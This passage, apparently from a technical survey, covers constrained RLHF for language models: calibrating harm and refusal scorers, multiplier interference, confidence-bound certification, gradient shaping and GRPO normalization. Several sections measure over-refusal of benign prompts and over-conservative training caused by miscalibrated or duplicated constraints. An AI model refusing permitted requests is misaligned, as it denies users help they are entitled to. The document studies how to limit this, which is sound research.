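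The scorer's average refusal probability on benign prompts was 0.18, while the labeled refusal rate was 0.02. With this bias of 0.16, a 10% refusal budget limits the actual refusal rate to −6%, which no model can meet. As predicted, the refusal multiplier kept rising, reaching 1.5 to 3.0, although the model was refusing only about 2% of benign requests. The resulting pressure against refusing made the harm budget harder to meet.

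To correct the scores, Han fitted a monotone map from the scorer's probabilities to the judge's labels, using responses collected throughout an unconstrained training run. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 0.01. Han used the mapped scores in the multiplier updates and the penalties, but kept the raw scores in the ordinary reward. The map is a step function, so it gives some different responses the same score, and using it in the reward too made the results worse.

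Averaged over three seeds, the rate of harmful responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts was 8.9% without a budget, 7.6% with a budget on raw scores, and 4.8% with a budget on calibrated scores. Calibrated scores gave a lower rate than raw scores in every seed. Both constrained versions used a form of GRPO that keeps its normalization from cancelling the multiplier. Refusals of held-out benign prompts averaged 4.0%, compared with 1.3% without a budget, so the model became somewhat more cautious but stayed well within the refusal limit.

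Simpler repairs reduced harm less than calibration did in single runs with a related version of GRPO. The harm rate was 7.1% with calibration, 9.0% without the refusal budget, and 9.5% with the budget raised to 26% to offset the bias of 0.16. With the higher budget, the refusal multiplier did return to zero, but the harm scores were also biased. They were 0.24 too low early in training, and the error shrank as the policy changed.

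Han also distorted the probabilities from a second scorer, Jev, without changing their order. Jev is a commercial model built to return calibrated probabilities. The multipliers below come from one seed, and the harm rates come from three seeds.

| Probability used in the constraint | Final multipliers (harm, refusal) | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, $p^{0.3}$ | 10, 10 (the cap) | 7.1% |
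| Unchanged | 1.42, 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 1.84, 0 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, $p^3$ | 0, 0 | 12.2% |

The multipliers settled at the same kind of point in all three seeds. This is good evidence for the proposition, since every row ranks responses identically. Deflating the scores made the budget inactive, and harm was no lower than in training without a budget. Inflating the scores didn't produce a bad model, but the developer's 10% did not affect the result.

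### How closely harm followed the budget

With Jev's unchanged scores, Han tried harm budgets of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Held-out harm was 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, respectively, compared with 12.2% without a budget. The policy met the loosest budget by the later part of training, so that budget's multiplier returned to zero. It didn't meet the tightest budget within 80 steps, when the scorer's average was still 9% and the multiplier was still rising.

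Tighter budgets therefore led to less harm, but the harm rates didn't match the budgets. These runs used only one seed, and the effect of the 0.10 budget varied widely across three seeds: harm fell from 12.2% to 7.6%, from 10.8% to 5.1%, and from 10.0% to 9.8%. The difference between the 0.10 and 0.05 results is much smaller than this variation.

Part of the mismatch comes from the prompts. Han trained on harmful prompts where the original model gave both harmful and acceptable answers, because such prompts provide a useful training signal. The budget limits harm on those prompts, not on the test set or on requests from real users.

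Short runs are another reason a model can end up safer than its budget requires. In one calibrated run, this happened because the multiplier had overshot. The labeled harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, and the mapped estimate was within three percentage points of it. The estimate was therefore at most about 6%, so the multiplier should still have been falling. With Han's step size of 0.5, an estimate four points below the budget lowers the multiplier by only 0.02 per step, so a multiplier near 2 would need about 100 more steps to reach zero.

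The remaining calibration error also limits how tight a budget can be. An error of 0.03 is tolerable with a 10% budget but exceeds a 2% budget.

A rate also depends on whose definition of harm the labels follow. The text-only judge found harm in 7.1% of one calibrated model's responses, which is within a 10% limit, but a second judge that could see the images found harm in 12.6%. A human annotator who labeled 200 responses agreed more closely with the text-only judge. Fitting the calibration map to labels from a different language model gave similar results, so the improvement doesn't depend on using the same judge for calibration and testing.

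Han's main results come from one small model. Han also checked an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the budget. The calibrated constraint correctly stayed inactive there, while the raw constraint raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. This suggests biased scores can matter for larger models too, but the check did not test how well the budgets work when a larger model has to change its behavior.

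### Bounding the average with confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated cost gives only an estimate of the average, because training uses a limited number of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training uses a deliberately strict constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold. The finished model then generates responses to $m$ test prompts, and the algorithm returns it only if

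$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the test costs, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. If the model fails this test, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. If the average cost is roughly normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the average test cost has to be at least about 0.1 below the threshold to pass.

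For costs with known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without assuming normality. With a yes/no cost and the same 4,000 prompts, it adds a margin of 1.7 percentage points, so certifying a harm rate of at most 5% requires an observed rate of 3.3% or less.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. Thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so they barely support the promised limit of 10%. Every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject a bad one. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12, but HC-RLHF had the advantage of training against a stricter limit.

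The guarantee concerns the learned cost, not harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so a cost of zero need not mark the border between safe and unsafe. A cost below −12 may mean that responses are very safe or that they are not safe enough. The test can't show which, because it measures sampling error and takes the cost model as given. It also assumes users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test set.

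### Certifying several constraints together

With $k$ constraints, the usual advice is to run each test at $\delta/k$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ upper bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, and so at most $\delta$. For ten constraints and $\delta = 0.1$, each test runs at 0.01. The normal quantile rises from 1.28 to 2.33, so keeping the same margin takes 3.3 times as many test prompts.

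This division is unnecessary if the developer only releases a model that passes all $k$ tests. Suppose the trained model really violates constraint $j$. To be released, it has to pass test $j$ by mistake, so

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ tests pass}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ passes}) \le \delta.$$

The other tests can only make release less likely, so each test can run at the full $\delta$, even if the costs are correlated. This extends Chittepu and colleagues' proof for one constraint and relies on the same condition, that the model is fixed before the test begins.

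The developer must still divide by $k$ to publish an upper bound for every harm and be confident that all the bounds hold. Repeated attempts need a similar correction, because each time a model fails and the developer trains another and tests it on fresh prompts, there is a new chance of passing a bad model. If there are at most five attempts, running every test at $\delta/5$ keeps the total chance of releasing a bad model within $\delta$.

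More constraints also make it harder for a good model to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 35%. The developer can raise that chance by training for more slack in every constraint, which may reduce helpfulness, or by collecting more test prompts. Dividing 4,000 prompts among 19 harm categories leaves about 210 for each. If none of the 210 responses is harmful, the exact binomial upper bound on the harmful-response rate at 90% confidence is 1.1%, compared with 0.06% for 4,000 prompts.

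### Limiting every response

A model can pass any of these tests and still give a very harmful response. Despite its name, Certifiable Safe RLHF also limits the average cost during training, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so a limit on each response's cost has to apply when the model generates text.

Pandit and colleagues propose best-of-$n$ sampling that scores each candidate by its reward minus a large penalty for cost above the threshold. If the penalty is large enough and at least one candidate is within the threshold, the chosen response can exceed it only slightly. They report that over 90% of responses are safe with ten candidates, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The chosen response can still be unsafe if all the candidates are unsafe or the cost model is wrong.

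A developer without a reliable filter can still use a yes/no cost to bound how often harmful responses occur. To be 90% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the developer needs the model to answer about 2,300 randomly chosen prompts without a harmful response. A bound of one in a million requires about 2.3 million prompts.

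## How multipliers interfere with one another

Two multipliers interfere when changing one alters the average cost that the other controls, or how strongly the other influences training. Some of this interference comes from the alignment problem itself, because some harms rise and fall together. Some comes from the gradients, because every constraint adjusts the same network weights. The training algorithm adds more interference if it rescales the multipliers or lets them lag behind the policy. A perfect optimizer would leave only the interference that comes from the problem itself.

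### Harms that occur together or apart

The second derivative of the dual function, the best penalized value for given multipliers, measures how strongly the problem itself links two constraints. Huang and colleagues show that it equals the covariance of the two costs divided by $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial\lambda_i\,\partial\lambda_j} = -\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c_i]}{\partial\lambda_j} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}(c_i,c_j)\big].$$

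When $i = j$, the covariance is a variance, so raising a multiplier never raises its own cost. If two different costs have positive covariance, responses with more of one harm tend to have more of the other, so penalizing one lowers both. If the covariance is negative, the harms tend to replace each other, and penalizing one raises the other.

The four-response example had equal reference probabilities, which made the two harms independent. If the reference model instead gives the harmless response and the doubly harmful one 40% of the time each, and each response with a single harm 10% of the time, the harms tend to occur together. Swapping the 40% and 10% figures makes them tend to occur separately. Each harm still adds one point of reward, with $\beta = 1$ and each limit set to 0.2.

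| | Together | Independent | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $c_2$, no limits | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Average $c_2$, limit on $c_1$ only | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| $\lambda_1$, limit on $c_1$ only | 2.96 | 2.39 | 1.82 |
| Each multiplier, both limits | 1.88 | 2.39 | 3.51 |
| Each average cost, if both penalties use the single-limit multiplier | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

When the harms occur together, a penalty on the first mostly lowers the probability of the response that has both, so the second harm drops from 0.83 to 0.51 even without its own limit. With both limits in force, both penalties lower the probability of that same response, so each multiplier can be lower. When the harms occur apart, penalizing the first moves probability to the response that has only the second, and a limit on the second moves it back. Both multipliers have to reach 3.51 before the harmless response, which the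 reference model gives only 10% of the time, becomes common enough to meet both limits.

The last row shows the result of tuning each penalty separately and then applying both. In the first case, each harm occurs 5% of the time instead of 20%, and the average reward falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In the last case, each harm occurs about twice as often as its limit allows.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with fixed penalties in a simulated video-game arena. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Every weight worked for the marker requirement alone. With the lava requirement added, 2 of 49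 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A coarse grid can miss a small region of good weights, but such a region becomes harder to find by trial and error with each added requirement.

The formula divides by $\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty makes this kind of interference stronger. The same covariance produces ten times the shift at $\beta = 0.1$ as at $\beta = 1$. The covariance is computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so it is zero if privacy violations and violent content arise on different prompts. An unrestricted policy could then adjust one without affecting the other.

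With three or more active constraints, the covariance between two costs doesn't by itself determine how their multipliers affect each other. For small changes in the thresholds, the multipliers change by $-\beta$ times the inverse of the whole covariance matrix times the change in thresholds. Two costs that rise and fall together can therefore still raise each other's multipliers when a third constraint is active. Huang and colleagues' theory covers this case, but their experiments used one constraint, and they planned to test several once suitable datasets existed.

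### Duplicate costs and incompatible limits

If two cost models measure the same thing, many combinations of multipliers give the same policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the optimal multipliers are unique when the costs are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them depends on the prompt alone. So a cost model is still a duplicate if it differs from another only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

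Adding an exact copy of the first cost, with the same threshold, to the example with independent harms leaves the best policy unchanged, but any two non-negative multipliers for the copies that sum to 2.39 now produce it. A multiplier then no longer measures how much the achievable reward changes when its threshold moves. Loosening one of the two thresholds gains nothing because the other still holds, while tightening one has its full effect. If one threshold is even slightly tighter, its multiplier is the full 2.39 and the other falls to zero. A developer who looked only at the multipliers might wrongly conclude that the cost with the zero multiplier had become harmless. Near-duplicates also slow the search for multipliers, because the dual function is almost flat in the direction that shifts weight from one multiplier to the other.

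Limits can also be achievable separately but not together. Suppose every response to a set of borderline requests either helps or refuses, and the labels count any help as harmful. A policy can easily meet a 40% limit on harm or a 40% limit on refusals, but not both, because the two rates add up to 100%. With equal step sizes for the multipliers, primal-dual training settles at an even split, which misses each limit by 10 percentage points. Both multipliers then keep rising at the same rate. The difference between them stays constant, so the split doesn't change, but the reward for good writing has less and less influence relative to the growing penalties.

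*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* lists as a limitation that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others. In its math experiments, the team avoided the problem by setting the threshold for correct answers according to model size, at 75% for 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for 3 billion and 95% for 7 billion. A limit that only appears impossible to meet causes the same problem, as when Han's miscalibrated refusal score kept its multiplier rising and weakened the harm budget.

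### Redundant and conflicting gradients

Constraints on different harms can interfere even if the harms never arise on the same prompts, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training a model to refuse violent requests may also make it refuse medical ones. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies pairs of constraints by the angle between their gradients, the directions in which changing the weights raises each cost fastest. It calls two constraints redundant if the cosine of that angle is above a chosen positive threshold, and conflicting if it is below a chosen negative one.

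Their example is a car that should stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation they draw, staying in lane and avoiding a collision require nearly the same change in driving, while staying in lane and keeping up speed require opposite changes. Whether two limits conflict in this way depends on the current policy. A better driver could meet all three, so conflicting gradients don't mean that the limits are incompatible.

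Yao and colleagues acknowledge that neither redundant nor conflicting constraints are a problem in principle, because following the average of all the gradients should still lead to the best policy. The problems arise during training. When two redundant constraints respond to the same violation, both multipliers rise, and their combined penalty grows about twice as fast as needed. The policy then gives up reward for more safety than the limits require. Conflicting gradients can hold the policy near a poor local optimum and keep it from exploring.

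Gradient shaping removes some of the constraint gradients before each policy update. It puts the constraints in random order and keeps the first. It then goes through the rest and skips any that is redundant or in conflict with one already kept. Finally, it picks one of the kept gradients at random and multiplies it by the fraction of constraints kept. The random order gives every constraint a chance to be included over time. Yao and colleagues prove a convergence bound, but its error term grows with the number of gradients removed.

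They tested the method on simulated robots. The table shows one of their tasks, in which a car earns reward for following a circular path and trains with PPO and learned multipliers. The first version limits crossing the boundary and driving too fast, and these two constraints are likely to be redundant. The second also limits driving too slowly. The cost shown is the largest ratio of any cost to its limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

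| Constraint gradients used | Two costs: reward | Two costs: worst cost | Three costs: reward | Three costs: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 137 | 0.61 | 18 | 3.13 |
| One at random | 233 | 1.85 | 211 | 1.85 |
| Most violated only | 166 | 0.81 | −7 | 5.99 |
| Gradient shaping | 221 | 1.04 | 199 | 0.62 |

With two costs, using all the gradients left much of the allowed cost unused and got far less reward than gradient shaping, which is consistent with over-conservatism. With three costs, using all the gradients got almost no reward and still exceeded a limit, although results varied widely across the five seeds. Gradient shaping also worked well when the team added more constraints with similar speed and boundary limits. It did less well on a harder task, where a car had to reach a goal under three limits. Gradient shaping met the limits but got a reward of only 2.2, compared with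 9.8 for picking a constraint at random, which exceeded a limit by 93%.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of removing redundant and conflicting gradients from the effect of weaker constraint pressure. For given multipliers, picking one of $N$ gradients at random produces on average only $1/N$ of the pressure of adding them all. Gradient shaping produces at most that much. Some of its advantage over the first row may therefore come from the weaker pressure, which would also explain the high rewards in the second row. The lower violations of gradient shaping compared with random selection are better evidence that the filtering itself helps.

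Using one constraint at a time may also be slow when a policy starts out violating several limits, as *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) points out. Its method looks for a single update that reduces every violated cost while keeping the others within their limits. Yao and colleagues note that the method works with only one family of algorithms.

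### Multipliers that share a fixed total

Some algorithms build competition into the multipliers themselves. Roy and colleagues found that a constraint on a behavior that takes long to learn can build up a very large multiplier, which leads to oversized policy updates. They therefore passed the multipliers through a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and forces them to sum to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k.$$

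Training adjusts the exponents $z_k$, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight left for the main reward. With ten constraints and all the exponents equal, the main reward gets 9% of the total weight. With two constraints, raising one constraint's exponent from 0 to 5 while the others stay at 0 gives that constraint 98.7% of the weight. The main reward and the other constraint fall to less than 1% each, even though the other constraint's cost has not changed.

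The softmax keeps the ratio between the other constraint and the reward the same, so it doesn't change how those two trade off, but it does shrink both relative to any KL penalty outside the total. Roy and colleagues were more concerned that the agent makes almost no progress on the main task while it is still trying to satisfy many constraints. They added task success as another constraint, so that it also gets a multiplier that can grow.

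Without a fixed total, multipliers don't compete this way. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each budget its own multiplier and updates them all in parallel from one batch. Its derivation omits two of GRPO's normalization steps because they don't preserve the gradient of the Lagrangian. One of them, division by the standard deviation, matters a great deal.

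### Normalizing a mixed reward

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average of the group sampled for the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. With constraints, the obvious approach is to mix the reward and costs into one score, $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, and then normalize it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that this gives

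$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lambda_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{k,i},$$

where each $Z$ is a component normalized on its own, and $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the reward, cost $k$ and the mixed score within the group. The weights that actually drive training therefore differ from the multipliers. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while an uncorrelated cost has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The effective weights are 0.67 on the reward and 0.74 on the cost, so a ratio of nine to one has become slightly less than one to one.

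The paper's theorem describes how the update responds to a change in one multiplier. Let $N_k$ be the policy gradient of cost $k$ before any division by a standard deviation, and let $g$ be the full update. Then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, C_k)}{\sigma_S^2}\,g.$$

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost $k$. The second term rescales the whole update, including the parts for the reward and every other cost. The published theorem also includes the softmax, which adds the competition described above.

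Within a single group, this rescaling affects all components equally, so the ratio between any two other components stays the same. But each prompt has its own $\sigma_S$, so the ratios can shift over a batch. Suppose privacy and violence costs both vary on some prompts, while only helpfulness varies on the rest. Raising the privacy multiplier increases $\sigma_S$ on the first set of prompts, which weakens the violence signal there but leaves the helpfulness signal on the other prompts unchanged.

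Normalization can also cancel a multiplier. If all the responses in a group get the same reward and only one cost varies, dividing by $\sigma_S$ removes $\lambda_k$ from the formula, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.9.

Constrained GRPO normalizes each component before mixing them, so each multiplier is the effective weight on its component and the second term disappears. As the paper acknowledges, the algorithm then no longer optimizes the original Lagrangian exactly. If one response in a group of 16 violates the limit, its normalized cost is 3.9, whereas if half the group violates it, each violating response has a normalized cost of 1. Rare violations therefore get extra emphasis, and a multiplier no longer gives the exact rate at which reward is traded against cost.

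The team first compared the two orders on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting lava steps and low battery to 1% each. Mixing first drove both rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers stayed small. Normalizing first let the rates rise toward 1% and gave more consistent results across five seeds. In a test with fixed weights, mixing first nearly eliminated lava steps at a weight of just 0.01. The cancellation described above is a likely explanation. The agent earns reward only at the goal, so many groups must have contained no difference in reward.

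The next test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans a car's path, with 99% targets for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On real test scenes, normalizing first raised compliance with the drivable area from 78.9% to 92.8%, while mixing first raised it to 88.7%. On harder synthetic scenes, normalizing first scored 0.516 overall and mixing first scored 0.436, while PPO with multipliers (PPO-Lagrangian) reached 0.536. The multipliers also interfered with one another during training: once the car was staying on the drivable area, collisions became more frequent, and the collision multiplier rose sharply while the drivable-area multiplier fell.

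The math experiments are closest to ordinary language-model training. The models solved GSM8K problems with constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer, and the main reward favored short responses. One baseline was *GDPO* (2026), which also normalizes each reward separately but combines them without thresholds.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
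|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, mix first | 0.640 | 0.751 | 0.731 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize first | 0.712 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 257 |
| *GDPO* | 0.629 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 127 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 | 0.642 | 0.891 | 328 |

At 7 billion parameters, mixing first produced very short responses and got 73.1% of the problems right, fewer than the 3-billion-parameter model did. Normalizing first raised this to 88.7%. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a learned value function instead of comparing responses within a group, reached 89.1%. This supports the view that GRPO's normalization, rather than the constraints themselves, caused the low score. But PPO-Lagrangian did worst on the smaller models, so the evidence is mixed.

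These results are among the few from a language model with three constraints. The paper reports that every method met its thresholds on the training problems, but if mixing first reached 95% correct in training, its 73.1% on the test is a far bigger drop than the "small shift" the paper describes. The table gives no spread across seeds. All three constraints use simple checks with right or wrong answers, so learned cost models might behave differently.

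### Why the updates circle the solution

A multiplier can also overshoot simply because it reacts late. Li and colleagues explain this with the game $\min_y \max_x x^\top A y$, in which $x$ plays the part of the policy and $y$ the part of the multipliers. In the simplest case, each is a single number and $A$ is a number $\sigma$. If both sides update at the same time with step size $\alpha$, then

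$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\sigma y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha\sigma x_t.$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$, but squaring and adding the two equations shows that each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, so the pair spirals outward. With $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, the pair circles the solution every 63 steps, and its distance from the solution doubles about every 139 steps. If the update to $y$ uses the new value of $x$, the pair stays on a closed loop instead. In training, the multiplier is still too high when the cost has come down to its threshold, so the cost keeps falling.

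The average over a full circle is still close to the solution, but Pandit and colleagues object that developers can't average the parameters of a large model.

The simple game leaves out the KL penalty, which dampens the circling. If the policy's update also includes a pull of strength $\beta$ back toward zero, the spiral turns inward as long as $\alpha\sigma^2 < \beta$. Duplicate constraints can cause instability as well as over-conservatism, because with $k$ copies of the same constraint the condition becomes $k\alpha\sigma^2 < \beta$. Ten near-copies therefore need a step size about ten times smaller.

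Oscillation also depends on where the threshold is set. *ReLOAD* (2023) argues informally that thresholds near either end of a cost's range rarely cause oscillation, because one signal then dominates and the problem is almost one with a single reward. Thresholds in the middle are harder. If so, a 1% limit on harm should be less prone to oscillation than a target at a reward model's proxy point, which usually lies well inside the range of scores.

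Optimistic methods correct for the delay by predicting the next gradient. The simplest version replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If a cost was 2 above its threshold at the last step and is 1 above it now, the corrected violation is 0, so the multiplier stops rising before the cost reaches the threshold. When both sides of the simple game use this correction with $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, the distance to the solution halves about every 137 steps. Over many steps, the corrected updates add up to the usual multiplier plus a term proportional to the current violation.

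*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proved that an optimistic method converges at a linear rate in constrained Markov decision processes. Li and colleagues adapt the idea to RLHF. Their algorithm predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses those predictions to update them. They prove that if the policy can be any distribution over responses, the distance of the latest policy and multipliers from the solution is at most a fixed multiple of a quantity that shrinks by a constant factor each step. The result holds for any number of constraints, but the step sizes they suggest shrink with the square root of that number.

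For a neural network, they prove only that training reaches a neighborhood of the solution. The size of this neighborhood depends on errors in the policy updates and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. That probability is tiny when responses are long, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful in practice.

The first test was a problem with two responses, $\beta = 0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6. The plain method diverged and the optimistic one converged. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous plain updates would also have converged if the multiplier's step size had been below about 0.24, so the optimistic method's advantage here is that it converges with larger steps.

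The language-model test used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The team chose step sizes large enough to make plain primal-dual training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the plain version became less safe. However, the policy trained with ordinary PPO and only the multiplier used the optimistic correction, so the test covered a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. The test also used only one cost and large steps, so it couldn't show whether optimism helps several multipliers settle together or is worth using with small steps.

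### Gradient and weighting remedies on language models

No published work seems to have applied gradient shaping to a language model with several learned multipliers. The method needs a separate gradient for each cost. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this means an extra backward pass per cost and comparisons between vectors with 7 billion entries.

Related methods exist for language models, though they handle conflicting objectives rather than enforce thresholds. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes a way to find an update that accounts for both user-chosen weights and the conflict between gradients. It reports better trade-offs than existing methods of this kind on summarization and safety tasks, across several model families.

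*MCPDisCo* (2026) trains tool-using agents with one reward for reasoning and another for actions. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the method removes from each the part that works against the other. According to the paper, this doesn't guarantee steady improvement on both rewards, because real training steps are finite and gradient estimates are noisy.

Removing the part of one gradient that opposes another can also weaken a safety constraint. If the cosine between the safety and reasoning gradients is −0.9, the projection leaves only 44% of the safety gradient's length. *SAVeR²* (2026), which uses a projection to protect a model's reasoning during safety training, notes that severe conflicts can reduce the safety signal so much that alignment suffers, so it tries to limit how much of that signal is removed.

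Methods based on gradient conflict may also miss some interference. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained Qwen models for accuracy, brevity and clarity with nine ways of combining the rewards, including a Lagrangian primal-dual method. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eight of the nine made responses shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. Accuracy fell even when the gradients didn't strongly conflict. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same training procedure, only the fixed weighted sum had this problem, so results from one base model may not carry over to another.

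Their explanation again uses a covariance. For a small step of size $\eta$, the expected change in objective $m$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}(r_m, s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the combined score. An objective improves only if the responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective. An easy objective can dominate $s$ and leave a harder one with a covariance near or below zero, although the harder one has a positive weight. The covariance also changes as the policy changes, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later.

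Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its reward and the training signal falls below a target. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy with COVER fell 0.101 from its peak and ended at 0.435, compared with a fall of 0.149 and a final accuracy of 0.358 with fixed weights. COVER takes less computation than projection because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective. But its target applies to the covariance, so unlike a constraint multiplier, it doesn't hold any objective at a level the developer has chosen.

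## How thresholds trace the trade-off between safety and helpfulness

Each constrained run produces a model with a single balance between safety and helpfulness. To find other balances, a developer has to change the thresholds and solve the problem again. The outcomes worth considering make up the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The reference model usually lies well inside the front, so training can make it both safer and more helpful at first. Safe RLHF's gains in both safety and helpfulness are therefore compatible with a trade-off at the front.

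The epsilon-constraint method traces the Pareto front by optimizing one objective with a threshold on each of the others, then changing the thresholds and repeating. Constrained RLHF is a single step of this procedure. The main alternative is to sweep fixed weights, training a model on $r - \lambda c$ for each of several values of $\lambda$ and recording its reward and cost.

### Why thresholds and weights reach the same front

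Suppose that a policy can be any distribution over responses. Let $v(d)$ be the highest value of the objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, among policies whose average cost is at most $d$. Take the best policies for two thresholds, $d$ and $d'$, and draw each response from one or the other with equal probability. The average cost of this mixture is at most halfway between the thresholds. Its objective is at least halfway between the two values, because the KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of the two divergences. Therefore

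$$v\Big(\frac{d+d'}{2}\Big) \ge \frac{v(d)+v(d')}{2}.$$

The set of attainable outcomes is convex, so its edge never curves inward. At any point on the edge, the slope is the multiplier, and using that multiplier as a fixed weight leads to the same point, however many costs there are.

Thresholds and weights place points differently on the trade-off curve. Suppose a harmful response earns one extra unit of reward and the reference model gives a harmful response half the time. A weight of $\lambda$ then leads to a harm rate of $\sigma((1-\lambda)/\beta)$.

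| Weight on harm | Harm rate, $\beta = 1$ | Harm rate, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 12% | under 0.01% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a developer who tried weights of 0, 1 and 2 would see harm almost always, half the time and almost never, respectively. Limits of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on the harm rate would give four evenly spaced points, with multipliers that all lie between 0.86 and 1.14. On real prompts, the reward for harm varies, so the harm rate changes more gradually with the weight, but the developer still doesn't know in advance which weights are worth trying.

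Without a KL penalty, the front in this example becomes a straight line. A threshold of 30% on the harm rate still picks out one point on it, but no weight can pick out a point between the ends. Every weight below 1 makes the policy always harmful, every weight above 1 makes it always harmless, and at exactly 1 all harm rates are equally good. The KL penalty bends the line, so that each weight has a single best policy.

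Published curves usually plot average reward against average cost and leave out the KL divergence. This can mislead readers, since a policy trained with a smaller $\beta$ may look better on both axes only because it has moved further from the reference model. A fair comparison would use the same $\beta$ for every policy or report each policy's divergence.

### Dents in a neural network's front

A neural network can't reproduce every mixture of its policies, so its attainable set may not be convex. For this reason, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* leaves neural-network policies to future work.

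Suppose a network can express only three policies, with harm rates of 0%, 50% and 100% and objective values of 0, 0.4 and 1. With a weight of $\lambda$ on harm, their scores are 0, $0.4 - 0.5\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. The most harmful policy scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the harmless one does when $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1, those two tie at 0 and the middle policy scores −0.1. So no fixed weight selects the middle policy, although it lies on the Pareto front.

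A 50% threshold would select the policy in the dent if training solved the constrained problem exactly. Primal-dual training doesn't, because it maximizes a weighted sum at each step, so the multiplier would hover around 1 while the policy jumped between the two extremes. The depth of the dent is the duality gap described earlier. At a 50% threshold the gap is 0.1, because the dual value is 0.5 and the best permissible policy reaches only 0.4.

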